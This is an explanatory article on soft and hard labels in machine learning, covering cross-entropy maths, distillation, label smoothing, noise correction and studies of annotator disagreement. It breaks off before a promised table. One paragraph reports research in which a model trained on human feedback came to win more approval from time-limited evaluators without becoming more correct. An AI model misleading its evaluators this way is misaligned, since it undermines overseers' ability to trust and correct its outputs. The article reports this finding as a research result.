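# Soft and hard labels: how a supervisor's uncertainty changes what a model learns

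## What soft and hard labels are and where they come from

Suppose a chemist is 70% sure that an answer to an exam question is correct, and her verdict will be used to train a machine learning model. She can record the verdict as either "correct" or 0.7. The word "correct" is a *hard label*, a single answer that training treats as certain. The number 0.7 is a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each possible answer, here 0.7 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect".

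The chemist is the *supervisor*, meaning whoever or whatever supplies the labels. A supervisor can be a person, a group of annotators or another model. The model that trains on the labels is the *student*. Training pushes the student's predictions towards the labels, so with the hard label a perfect student would predict "correct" with full certainty, but with the soft label full certainty would be a mistake because the target is a probability of 0.7.

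Soft labels can hold more detail when there are more possible classes. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) give the example of a photo whose hard label is "dog", while its soft label also gives some probability to "wolf" and "coyote". In their cost analysis, they assume that a soft label over k classes costs about k times as much to collect as a hard one. They also consider a cheaper compromise, the sparse soft label, in which people give probabilities for only the few most relevant classes.

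### Three labels from ten votes

If ten chemists vote on the same answer, and seven say "correct" and three say "incorrect", the vote shares form a soft label of 0.7. You can turn this into a hard label in two ways. A *top-answer label* is the answer with the most votes, here "correct", and it stays the same throughout training. A *sampled hard label* is drawn at random, with a 70% chance of "correct" and a 30% chance of "incorrect". Training usually runs through the data many times, so the label can vary if it is redrawn each time.

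| Label | Target for "correct" / "incorrect" | Over ten passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.7 / 0.3 | The same target every time |
| Top-answer label | 1 / 0 | The same target every time |
| Sampled hard label | 1 / 0 or 0 / 1 | "Correct" about seven times, "incorrect" about three |

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compare all three on images. They sample a new label for each image at the start of every epoch (one pass through the data). In a less random variant, they shuffle each image's votes once and use one per epoch, so ten votes split seven to three produce exactly that split over ten epochs. This variant needs the raw votes, whereas random sampling needs only the probabilities.

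The top-answer label loses the most information about the vote. Votes of seven to three and ten to nothing both produce the label "correct", so no one can recover the vote from the label alone.

### Where soft labels come from

Researchers can get soft labels from people in two ways, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI. They can collect ordinary votes and compute each label's share, or ask annotators for probabilities directly.

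Counting votes requires small decisions, such as how to treat ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie between two responses as half a vote for each. If six of ten annotators prefer response A, two prefer response B and two call it a tie, A gets seven votes and B gets three, which gives a soft label of 0.7 for A. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of a population's opinion. If a population were split exactly in half over a question, ten people chosen at random would cast seven or more votes for a given answer about 17% of the time.

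Asking annotators for probabilities takes fewer people than collecting many votes. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins and colleagues (2022) ask each annotator for a distribution over the classes, then combine these distributions. An annotator may give probabilities for only the two most likely classes, or rule a few classes out, so the researchers have to choose a rule for distributing the remaining probability. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) also uses annotators' self-reported confidence to get soft labels from a small pool of people. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, point out that people often struggle to quantify their uncertainty accurately. However, an expert's stated confidence is available even for a logged one-off event, where nobody can go back and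 collect more votes.

A third source is another model. A trained classifier outputs a probability for every possible answer, and in *knowledge distillation* those outputs become the soft labels for a student model. Weak-to-strong training, in which the supervisor is less capable than the student, can use them too. These labels look like vote shares, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh note that they reflect the teacher model's confidence, whereas vote shares reflect ambiguity in the task.

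*Label smoothing* is the odd one out, because it makes a soft label from a hard one without consulting anybody. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed it as a way to keep a model from becoming too confident. The method takes a fixed fraction ε of the probability away from the labelled class and, in its usual form, spreads it evenly over all K classes:

new label = (1 − ε) × hard label + ε/K for every class

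The 2015 experiments used 1,000 image classes and ε = 0.1, so the labelled class received 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. Error rates fell by about 0.2 percentage points. With the chemist's two possible verdicts, the same ε would turn every "correct" into 0.95, however sure she was. *MaxSup* (2025) still defines the technique this way.

Vote shares, stated probabilities and model outputs vary from one example to the next, so they can carry information about each example. Label smoothing adds no such information, since it gives a photo of a dog the same small probability of being a wolf as of being a teapot, and gives a blurred photo of a dog the same target as a sharp one. Evidence that smoothing helps is therefore weak evidence that training on a supervisor's uncertainty helps.

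### Cross-entropy, entropy and calibration

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far a prediction is from its label. The usual one is *cross-entropy*. If the label gives probability p to each answer and the student predicts q, then

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log q

with the sum running over all the answers. The loss is large when the student puts a low probability on an answer that the label favours. A hard label fits the same formula, since it amounts to a distribution with probability 1 on one answer and 0 elsewhere.

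If a student predicts "correct" with probability 0.9, its loss against the top-answer label is −log 0.9, or 0.105 with natural logarithms. Its loss against the soft label of 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or about 0.765, and nearly all of that comes from the 30% probability that the soft label gives to "incorrect". If the student lowers its prediction to 0.7, its loss rises to 0.357 against the top-answer label but falls to 0.611 against the soft label.

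With sampled hard labels, the student that predicts 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on about seven passes in ten and 2.303 on the other three. The average is 0.765, the same as for the soft label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that this holds for any label distribution and any prediction, so the two methods optimise the same loss on average but differ in how much individual steps vary around that average.

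*Entropy* measures how spread out a label's probability is across the possible answers. It equals the cross-entropy of the label with itself, so it is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any student can reach on that label. A label with low entropy is *peaked*, meaning that nearly all of its probability is on one answer.

| Probability of the top answer (of two) | Entropy, natural logarithm | Entropy in bits |
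|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.881 |
| 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.993 |

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. Lowering the probability of the more likely answer from 0.95 to 0.7 adds 0.41 nats, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.55 adds only 0.08, so by this measure a supervisor who is 70% sure is already close to having no idea. Entropy also does not depend on which answer is more likely, so a label of 0.7 for "correct" has the same entropy as a label of 0.7 for "incorrect".

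*Calibration* describes whether the probabilities are accurate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.7. If seven are right, the model is calibrated at that level; if only four are, it is overconfident. The *expected calibration error*, a common summary measure, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. If four of those ten predictions were right, along with nine of another ten made at 0.9, the gaps would be 0.3 and 0, and the error would be 0.15.

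Peaked labels can be badly calibrated, as when a supervisor gives its answers 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Calibrated labels can also be useless. Pavlovic describes ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its output doesn't help tell the cats from the other pictures.

All of this assumes that each item has a right answer. For items on which annotators legitimately disagree, Pavlovic describes an alternative that compares the model's prediction for each item with the vote shares for that item. This comparison is stricter and needs many votes per item.

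### What a label of 0.7 can mean

A label of 0.7 doesn't show why the labeler is unsure. The chemist is unsure because she doesn't know a particular fact. The exam answer is either correct or incorrect, and after an hour with a textbook she would probably move her label close to 1 or 0.

Some questions have no single correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which annotators disagreed about which of two chatbot responses was better. In one case, the prompt was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. If seven in ten people prefer the shorter response, a label of 0.7 reflects a real difference in taste. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of that share, but would not push it towards 1.

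Careless labelling also produces the same number. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. According to one text, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to be judged was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement as following from the text, apparently because of a misreading, and rejected that label on seeing it again at least a month later. Another marked it as a contradiction and also later rejected the label, although two other annotators found the reasoning for it acceptable.

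When annotators reviewed their own labels for 500 items, they removed 129 of the 878 distinct labels. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so some disagreement remained after the mistakes were removed. Researchers had chosen the collection these items came from for its disagreements, so the rates of mistakes and disagreement would presumably be lower on ordinary data.

Vote shares alone cannot separate ignorance from difference of opinion. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Van Gogh painting for which a model predicts "contentment" and "sadness" at 50% each. Half the viewers may feel content and the other half sad, or every viewer may waver between the two. The prediction is calibrated in both cases, but it helps to find out whose perspective applies in the first case and to gather more evidence in the second. Standard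 training scores one prediction against one observed choice at a time, so the student learns the pooled 50/50 but not which situation produced it.

Asking an annotator to label the same item again can help separate a stable opinion from a random slip, but few researchers do it. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), found such a check in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. Harvey and colleagues also show that the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining annotators may fix carelessness, but it won't help with a photo too blurred for anyone to identify, and unclear instructions, which they treat as a separate problem, need rewriting. Several of the ten researchers they interviewed thought some of their items were ambiguous but still had to give each one a single "gold" label, because the next stage of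 the project required it.

The same problem affects language models trained on human feedback, because the people judging their outputs often cannot fully check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program. After the model was trained on human feedback, they approved its outputs more often, even though the outputs were not correct more often. Yet a typical preference dataset, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, stores only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, so training treats a hesitant guess about a fact and a firm preference on a matter of taste as equally certain.

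## What the mathematics says about training on uncertain labels

Treating a 70% guess as a certainty changes what a student model learns, and we can calculate by how much from the cross-entropy formula alone. Results about noisy or biased supervisors need stronger assumptions, several of which don't hold for human feedback.

### Prediction minus label

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer, which can be any number, and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called *softmax*. If z_k is the score for answer k, the student's probability for that answer is

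q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

with the sum running over all the answers. The logarithm of q_k is z_k − log Σ exp(z_j). Putting that into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the label's probabilities p_k add up to 1, gives

loss = log Σ exp(z_j) − Σ p_k z_k

Training adjusts the scores using the *gradient*, which measures how fast the loss rises as each score rises. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to z_k gives back q_k, and differentiating Σ p_k z_k gives p_k, so

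gradient for answer k = q_k − p_k

Each training step moves a score in the direction opposite to its gradient. If the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 and the soft label is 0.7, the gradient is 0.2 and the next step lowers the score. With a top-answer label, the gradient is −0.1 and the next step raises the score. If an untrained student starts at 0.5, either label raises the score, but the top-answer label gives a gradient that is larger in size (−0.5 compared with −0.2).

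With a soft label, the gradient reaches zero only when the prediction equals the label. The cross-entropy is the sum of the label's entropy, which the student can't change, and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between label and prediction, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the soft label itself. This doesn't hold for reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the formula.

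A hard label has no such stopping point, because softmax never outputs exactly 1. Predicting 0.7 takes a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, predicting 0.99 takes 4.6, and predicting 0.999 takes 6.9. The gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights limits it.

None of this depends on who supplied the label or why they were unsure, but it does assume that the student can adjust its scores for each item separately. If the student can't tell a group of items apart, its best prediction for all of them is the average of their labels.

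### What a top-answer label costs

Suppose the chemist labels a thousand exam answers 0.7. She is calibrated, so 700 of them are correct, but the student can't tell which.

A student trained on her soft labels predicts 0.7 for each of these cases. Its average loss against the true verdicts is 0.611 nats, the lowest possible for a 70/30 split.

Top-answer labels mark all thousand answers "correct", so training pushes the student's predicted probability of "correct" towards 1. If training ends at 0.99, the loss is 0.010 nats on each of the 700 correct answers and 4.605 on each of the 300 incorrect ones, for an average of 1.39. More training increases the average loss to 2.07 at 0.999, and every further tenfold cut in the probability of "incorrect" adds another 0.69.

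If the two students have to give a verdict, both answer "correct" every time and are right 70% of the time, so they would score the same on accuracy. But a lab that rechecks every answer rated below 0.9 would catch none of the 300 mistakes with the student that predicts 0.99, and all of them with the student that predicts 0.7, though it would have to recheck every answer.

### When the supervisor is miscalibrated

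Suppose the chemist is overconfident, and only half of the answers she labels 0.7 are correct. The student still learns to predict 0.7, because that is what the labels contain, and its average loss is 0.780 nats. A student that predicted 0.5 would have had an average loss of 0.693 nats.

She could also be underconfident, so that 95% of these answers are correct. The table gives the average loss in nats for each case.

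| True share correct among items labelled 0.7 | Best possible | Student predicts 0.7 (soft labels) | Student predicts 0.99 (top-answer labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.780 | 2.308 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 1.389 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.399 | 0.240 |

When the supervisor is overconfident, the loss is 0.087 nats higher than necessary for the student with soft labels and 1.6 nats higher for the student with top-answer labels. Top-answer labels do better when the supervisor is underconfident enough. The two students have equal loss when about 91% of her answers are correct, so soft labels are safer unless she is much more accurate than she thinks.

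### Sampled hard labels add noise but no bias

Hard labels sampled from the supervisor's probabilities give the same average loss and the same average gradient as soft labels. Suppose the supervisor and the student both give "correct" a probability of 0.7. A sampled label of "correct" produces a gradient of −0.3 on the student's score for "correct", and a sampled label of "incorrect" produces +0.7. The first is drawn 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the average gradient is zero, the same as for a soft label of 0.7.

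Individual steps are noisier, however. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that sampling adds a variance of

1 − Σ p_k²

to the gradient, summed over all the scores. At 0.7 this is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, and at 0.95 it is only 0.095. A fully certain label adds nothing, since every draw gives the same answer.

A top-answer label also adds no noise, but its gradient is wrong in the same direction at every step. For a true 70/30 split, the gradient is off by 0.3 on each of the two scores, a squared error of 0.18 that averaging over more steps doesn't reduce. Sampling a label gives a larger expected squared error, 0.42, but averaging does reduce it. After three independent draws it falls to 0.14, below the error of the top-answer label.

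The damage therefore comes from discarding the 30%, not from using hard labels. A student can learn a probability of 0.7 from labels that are only 1s and 0s if about three in ten are 0s.

The result assumes that each item's label is redrawn during training. If each item keeps a single draw throughout, a student large enough to memorise individual items will move towards certainty on each one. In an experiment on photos, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that predictions got steadily worse the longer they kept each draw fixed. Human feedback is usually fixed in this way, with one stored vote per item. The student can then recover the minority opinion only by generalising across similar items.

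### Why true probabilities help, and when they stop helping

So far we have assumed that the student has enough data to find its best prediction. When examples are few, soft labels have a second advantage, which *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains in terms of *bias* and *variance*. Bias is error that stays the same however much data there is, while variance is error that depends on which examples happen to be in the sample.

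Suppose an answer key marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and each answer in a group has a 70% chance of being correct. In a sample of ten such answers, there is a 15% chance that at most one is incorrect. A prediction of 0.9 then has a lower loss on the sample than 0.7, even though 0.7 is the better prediction. If every answer is instead labelled 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 always has the lowest loss.

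Menon and colleagues prove a general version of this result using the *Bayes class probabilities*, the true probability of each class given everything in the item. For any fixed student, using these probabilities as labels estimates its expected loss with no more variance than using observed outcomes. The variance is equal only if the student's loss on each item is the same whichever possible answer is true.

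The loss varies less from sample to sample when a model trains on true probabilities instead of sampled answers. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows directly from the law of total variance. Part of the variation comes from which items are in the sample and part from which answer each item got, and true probabilities remove the second part.

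The advantage fades as the dataset grows. With a hundred answers instead of ten, the chance that the sample favours 0.9 over 0.7 falls below 1%. Menon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with two overlapping classes, ten features and a linear student. True probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy than hard labels when the training set was small, but the gap narrowed as the set grew to 500 examples.

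Lower variance in the loss estimate doesn't by itself guarantee higher accuracy, and *Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that the argument leaves this link unexplained. Menon and colleagues derive an upper bound on the student's expected loss that tightens as the variance falls. Because it is only an upper bound, and on loss rather than accuracy, a student could have a tighter bound and the same accuracy. The result also requires the loss itself to be bounded. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability the student gives the true answer approaches zero, but a penalty on large weights can keep it bounded.

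A later paper, *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), examines the training steps as well as the final student. It finds that soft labels closer to the true probabilities also reduce the variance of the student's learning process. In its experiments, students trained on these labels reached higher accuracy and fluctuated less near the end of training.

### The bias from wrong probabilities

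No supervisor knows the true probabilities exactly. For a supervisor that only estimates them, Menon and colleagues show that the squared error in the student's measured loss is at most

variance / N + constant × (average distance between the soft labels and the true probabilities)²

where N is the number of training items. More data shrinks the variance term but not the distance term. If the chemist says 0.7 and the truth is 0.5, a million more of her labels will only make the student more reliable at predicting 0.7.

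The supervisor's label is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. If you instead observed the true outcomes of n similar answers and used the share that were correct, the expected squared error would be 0.25/n. By this rough comparison, her label has the lower error until you have seven outcomes. A biased soft label can therefore be worth using when outcomes are scarce.

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor measure of this bias, because a supervisor can choose the right answer and still give it an inaccurate probability. Menon and colleagues tested this in a simulation by distorting the true probabilities without changing which answer was most likely. At the extremes of their formula, a label of 0.7 becomes about 0.95 or almost exactly 0.5. The distorted supervisors were all equally accurate, but students were most accurate when trained on the undistorted labels.

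They found something similar with image classifiers. Deeper supervisor networks were more accurate, but beyond a depth of 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer network produced the best student. A review of the field, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), still gives this as the reason the most accurate supervisor may not be the best.

The distance term also shows that a calibrated label can differ from a true one. The chemist's 0.7 reflects her own ignorance, so a student that was better at chemistry could improve on predicting 0.7 for every answer in her pile. For that student, her labels are biased on every item, even though they are perfectly calibrated over the whole pile. Menon and colleagues therefore say that soft labels should mainly reflect randomness in the task, not gaps in the supervisor's knowledge. Human feedback on difficult material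 often reflects many such gaps.

The proof also requires the supervisor and the student to learn from separate samples. This is usually true when the supervisor is a person, but not when it is a model trained on the same data as the student. For models, Menon and colleagues point to a workaround called cross-fitting, from *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021), in which the supervisor labels only data that it did not train on. Finally, the proof assumes that the items are independent draws from one fixed source. This does not hold when people rate a chatbot's responses during training, because the chatbot produces the responses and they change as it learns.

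#### What counts as bias

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, also describe soft labels as trading higher bias for lower variance, but they measure bias against the dataset's hard label, which they treat as the truth. Any soft label therefore adds bias by definition, even one that matches the true probabilities exactly. They assume that variance falls, citing earlier experiments, whereas Menon and colleagues prove it for true probabilities.

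Their analysis is more useful for following individual examples. Write the gradient on the labelled class as

(q − 1) + (1 − p)

which adds up to q − p. The part in the first bracket pulls the prediction towards the hard label, and the part in the second pulls it back towards the soft one. Once the student is more confident than the supervisor, so that q is larger than p, the pull back is stronger. Zhou and colleagues call these cases *regularization samples*.

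In tests on images in 100 classes, students did worse when there were more regularization samples, the examples on which the supervisor was holding the student back. Yet removing the soft labels from those samples lowered accuracy from 74.92% to 74.59%, so the student was still learning something from them. Training on hard labels alone gave 73.26%. Keeping the soft labels on those samples but giving them less weight raised accuracy to 75.78%.

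#### Several votes and several classes

Averaging more votes reduces variance without adding bias, as long as the votes are independent. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that averaging k responses from a supervisor model shrinks the noise in the labels, and the resulting variation between students, to 1/k of what a single response gives. If annotators split 70/30 on a question, one vote has a variance of 0.21, and the average of ten independent votes has a variance of 0.021. But if the same sentence misleads all ten annotators, their votes carry closer to one vote's worth of information, and averaging does not remove their shared mistake.

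With more than two classes, a soft label can also be wrong in how it divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Sugiyama and Uchida split the error of a soft label built from a hard label into the error in the probability of the hard-labelled class and the error in the proportions among the remaining classes.

Suppose a photo's true label distribution is 70% dog, 20% wolf and 10% coyote, in a dataset with ten classes. A soft label that gives "dog" exactly 0.7 but spreads the other 0.3 evenly over the nine remaining classes has a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the true distribution. All of that error comes from how the label divides the 0.3, so asking the annotator for the next most likely animal would reduce it, but asking for a more precise confidence in "dog" wouldn't.

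When there are only two possible answers, any probability not given to one goes to the other, so a soft label adds only the supervisor's confidence to a hard one. The advice to collect information about the other classes is therefore less relevant to yes-or-no feedback.

Sugiyama and Uchida also derive an upper limit on the student's error after training on n items. When the soft labels are far from the truth, the largest term in this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) instead of the usual 1/√n. Cutting that term to a tenth would take 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times at the usual rate. Actual students may learn faster, since this is only an upper limit.

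### Biased soft labels can still teach the right answer

So far, we have judged labels by how close they are to the true probabilities. Labels that are much worse by this measure can still be good enough if the student only needs to give the right answer.

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, reduce each soft label to the set of its k most probable classes. They then define two quantities:

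- the *unreliability degree*, which is the probability that the true class is missing from the set
- the *ambiguity degree*, which is the highest probability with which any particular wrong class appears in the set

If the two add up to less than 1 for some k, a student can provably learn the right classifier, given enough data.

A supervisor for ten classes that always ranks a random wrong class first, and ranks the true class second 95% of the time, has zero accuracy. But for k = 2, its unreliability is 0.05 and each wrong class appears in about 12% of the sets, so the sum is about 0.17. If the top two classes get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the average label for a photo of a dog gives about 0.38 to "dog" and 0.07 to each of the other classes. A student that can't predict the supervisor's random choices will learn roughly that average and answer "dog".

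Yuan and colleagues deliberately built supervisors somewhat like this. On a set of photos in ten classes, supervisors that were less than 30% accurate trained students that reached 90% accuracy.

The theorem has two important limits. It counts a student's answer as an error only when it falls outside the set of top classes, but cross-entropy scores answers differently. It also requires the supervisor's mistakes to be scattered. With two possible answers, k can only be 1, and a supervisor who errs at random on 30% of each kind gives a sum of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which meets the condition. But in the chemist's pile, all 300 incorrect answers have "correct" as their top answer, so the ambiguity degree is 1 and the condition fails.

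People tend to make mistakes of this second sort, in which something about the item misleads them. A student can learn to recognise such items and repeat the mistake, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### Soft labels may need a smaller student

A soft label also changes how far training has to move a network's weights, which affects how large the network needs to be. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, study a student with one hidden layer on a task with two classes. They ask how many hidden neurons are enough to keep its error on the training data, averaged over the course of training, below ε. The answer depends on the *margin* γ, which is small when the classes are hard to separate:

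- soft labels: on the order of 1/(γ²ε) neurons
- hard labels: on the order of (1/γ⁴) × ln(1/ε) neurons

Leaving out constants, the requirement for a margin of 0.01 and a target error of 0.1 is 100,000 with soft labels and 230 million with hard labels. Hard labels have the lower requirement on an easier task with a margin of 0.3 and a target error of 0.01, at about 570 compared with 1,100 for soft labels.

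With hard labels, the gradient keeps widening the gap between the scores, so the proof has to let the weights move a distance that grows as 1/γ. The soft labels in this analysis come from an idealised, infinitely wide network whose score gaps never exceed 1, so every label lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The student can match these labels with equally small gaps, so its weights need to move much less.

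Both results give a number of neurons that is enough, but neither shows that a smaller network would fail. Mandal and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment, in which they trained students with a few hidden neurons to tell handwritten digits above 4 from the rest. With four neurons, accuracy was 88.84% on hard labels and 95.62% on soft labels from a larger network. With eight neurons, the accuracies were closer, at 95.77% and 96.58%. When they left out the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, which people and networks easily confuse, the four-neuron student's accuracy rose to 93.04% with hard labels and barely changed with soft labels.

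The theory doesn't fit human feedback well. It assumes that the classes are perfectly separable and that every soft label favours the right answer, so a label's softness reflects only how close an item is to the boundary, never the chance that the supervisor is wrong. But a chemist who gives a label of 0.7 may be favouring the wrong answer.

### Label smoothing and noise correction pull in opposite directions

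Sometimes the supervisor gives only hard labels, but you know roughly how often she is wrong. One option is label smoothing, which makes every label a little less certain. Another is to use her error rate to undo the errors on average, which makes the labels more extreme.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the correction for two classes. Suppose the supervisor flips the true label with a known probability ρ, the same for both classes. They replace the loss on each label with

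((1 − ρ) × loss on the observed label − ρ × loss on the opposite label) / (1 − 2ρ)

and prove that its average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label.

With a flip rate of 30%, this is 1.75 times the loss on the observed label minus 0.75 times the loss on the opposite one. In effect, the verdict "correct" becomes a target of 1.75 for "correct" and −0.75 for "incorrect". These targets aren't probabilities, but averaged over the supervisor's random errors they equal the true label. The table shows what happens to a correct answer when the supervisor marks it wrongly 30% of the time. The smoothing uses ε = 0.1.

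| Method | Target for "correct" if she marks it correct | Target if she marks it incorrect | Average target | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hard labels | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Label smoothing | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Noise correction | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Correction removes the bias but makes the variance about six times as large. Smoothing reduces the variance a little but moves the average target slightly further from the truth. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, show that the two methods are exact opposites when the noise is the same for every class. Smoothing adds a term that spreads the target evenly over the classes, and correction subtracts it. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) describes the correction as smoothing with a negative rate. For a 30% flip rate, the equivalent ε is −1.5, which gives the same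 targets of 1.75 and −0.75.

Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing helped when they replaced 20% of the training labels in several image datasets with random ones, although by this reasoning it should make the effect of noisy labels worse. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 70.86% to 71.55% with smoothing and to 73.35% with *forward correction*. This method, from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), leaves the labels unchanged and applies the known flip rates to the student's predictions before comparing them with the labels.

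Smoothing never changes which class has the highest probability, so a student with enough data would still learn the right answers. Smoothing improved accuracy by making the student fit individual labels less closely. On a dataset with 100 classes, the student recovered the true label for 53% of the corrupted training images with smoothing and 40% without it.

The methods that improved the student's accuracy did not reliably improve its calibration. On that dataset, the expected calibration error was 0.111 without any adjustment. Smoothing lowered it slightly to 0.108 at a rate of 0.1 but raised it to 0.156 at a rate of 0.2. Forward correction raised it to 0.153 and 0.165 at the same settings.

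Noise correction also works poorly on rare items. If the student sees only one example of a kind of item and its label is wrong, correction makes the mistake more extreme by giving the correct answer a target of −0.75. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that memorising corrected labels has a substantial chance of making the student worse on items that appear only a few times, and that smoothing is safer for those items.

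The guarantee from Natarajan and colleagues depends on four assumptions about the supervisor:

- **Her error rates are known.** Natarajan and colleagues tuned them on held-out data in their experiments, but for human feedback there is often no clean answer key to tune against.
- **Her errors depend only on the true class.** *Label Noise* (2023) notes that people make more mistakes when items are hard or need specialist knowledge, so one rate for a whole class will correct the easy items too much and the hard ones too little.
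- **Her errors are independent from one item to the next.** A misunderstanding of the instructions, or a style of writing that fools her, produces the same error many times.
- **The error rates for the two classes add up to less than 1.** If she rejects 40% of right answers and approves 70% of persuasive wrong ones, they add up to 1.1. Her approval is then evidence that an answer is wrong.

Unequal error rates also shift the student's decisions if nobody corrects for them. Suppose an evaluator approves 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A student that learns her labels perfectly will approve any answer with more than a 20% chance of being right, because she approves such answers more often than not.

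Correction also assumes that there is a true label to recover. If seven in ten people prefer the shorter of two responses, and a researcher corrects their votes for a supposed 30% error rate, the target becomes 1. The student then learns that everyone prefers the shorter response, just as it would from a top-answer label.

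## What records of human judgments show about labeller uncertainty

The calculations so far have taken the supervisor's probabilities as given. A soft label of 0.7 often comes from a few votes, and it is useful only if a second group of people would have split roughly the same way. Several researchers have checked whether such splits are repeatable by collecting dozens of judgments on each item.

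### Disagreements that more votes don't settle

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 pairs of sentences and asked 50 people per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. People answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unusable answers and unreliable raters, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

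If people were only making random errors around one right answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, though perhaps a wide one. The researchers fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs showed a consensus, but for 20% of them the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the held-back ratings better, so the extra clusters were not due to chance in who answered.

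Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested how context affects disagreement by showing people either two words, two sentences containing those words, or a whole paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness should not produce separate clusters of opinion, and the evidence for such clusters also grew between words and sentences.

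Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, to test how well language models match human disagreement, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

About two-thirds of the items came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, in which five people had labelled each item. Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of the five had agreed. With 100 new votes per item, the most common answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For one item, annotators judged whether a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music. Three of the original five said that this follows, but 93 of the new 100 said that it may or may not be true.

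These rates apply only to close votes. If every other label had stayed the same, the changed labels would make up about 4% and 5% of the full sets that the items came from. Some of those other labels would probably have changed too. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sorted their slider ratings into the original categories, the majority matched the original label on 79% of SNLI pairs and 71% of MNLI pairs, and they had not selected pairs for disagreement.

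More votes also don't always produce a majority. For one pair, the original labellers split three to two over whether someone gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety", and the new votes split exactly 50 to 50.

A vote share can still leave out uncertainty that a soft label is supposed to include. Nie and colleagues told unsure annotators to pick the category they thought best. If 100 annotators are each 70% sure of the same answer, all 100 will vote for it, and the soft label will give that answer a probability of 1.

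### How much five votes can tell you

Few datasets have 100 votes per item. If a share p of the population would choose an answer, the standard error of the share among n independent voters is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and five voters, this is about 0.20. Getting it down to 0.05 takes 84 voters.

Five votes on a question with two answers can also produce only three levels of peakedness, from splits of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. The table shows how often each split occurs for two populations, regardless of which answer wins.

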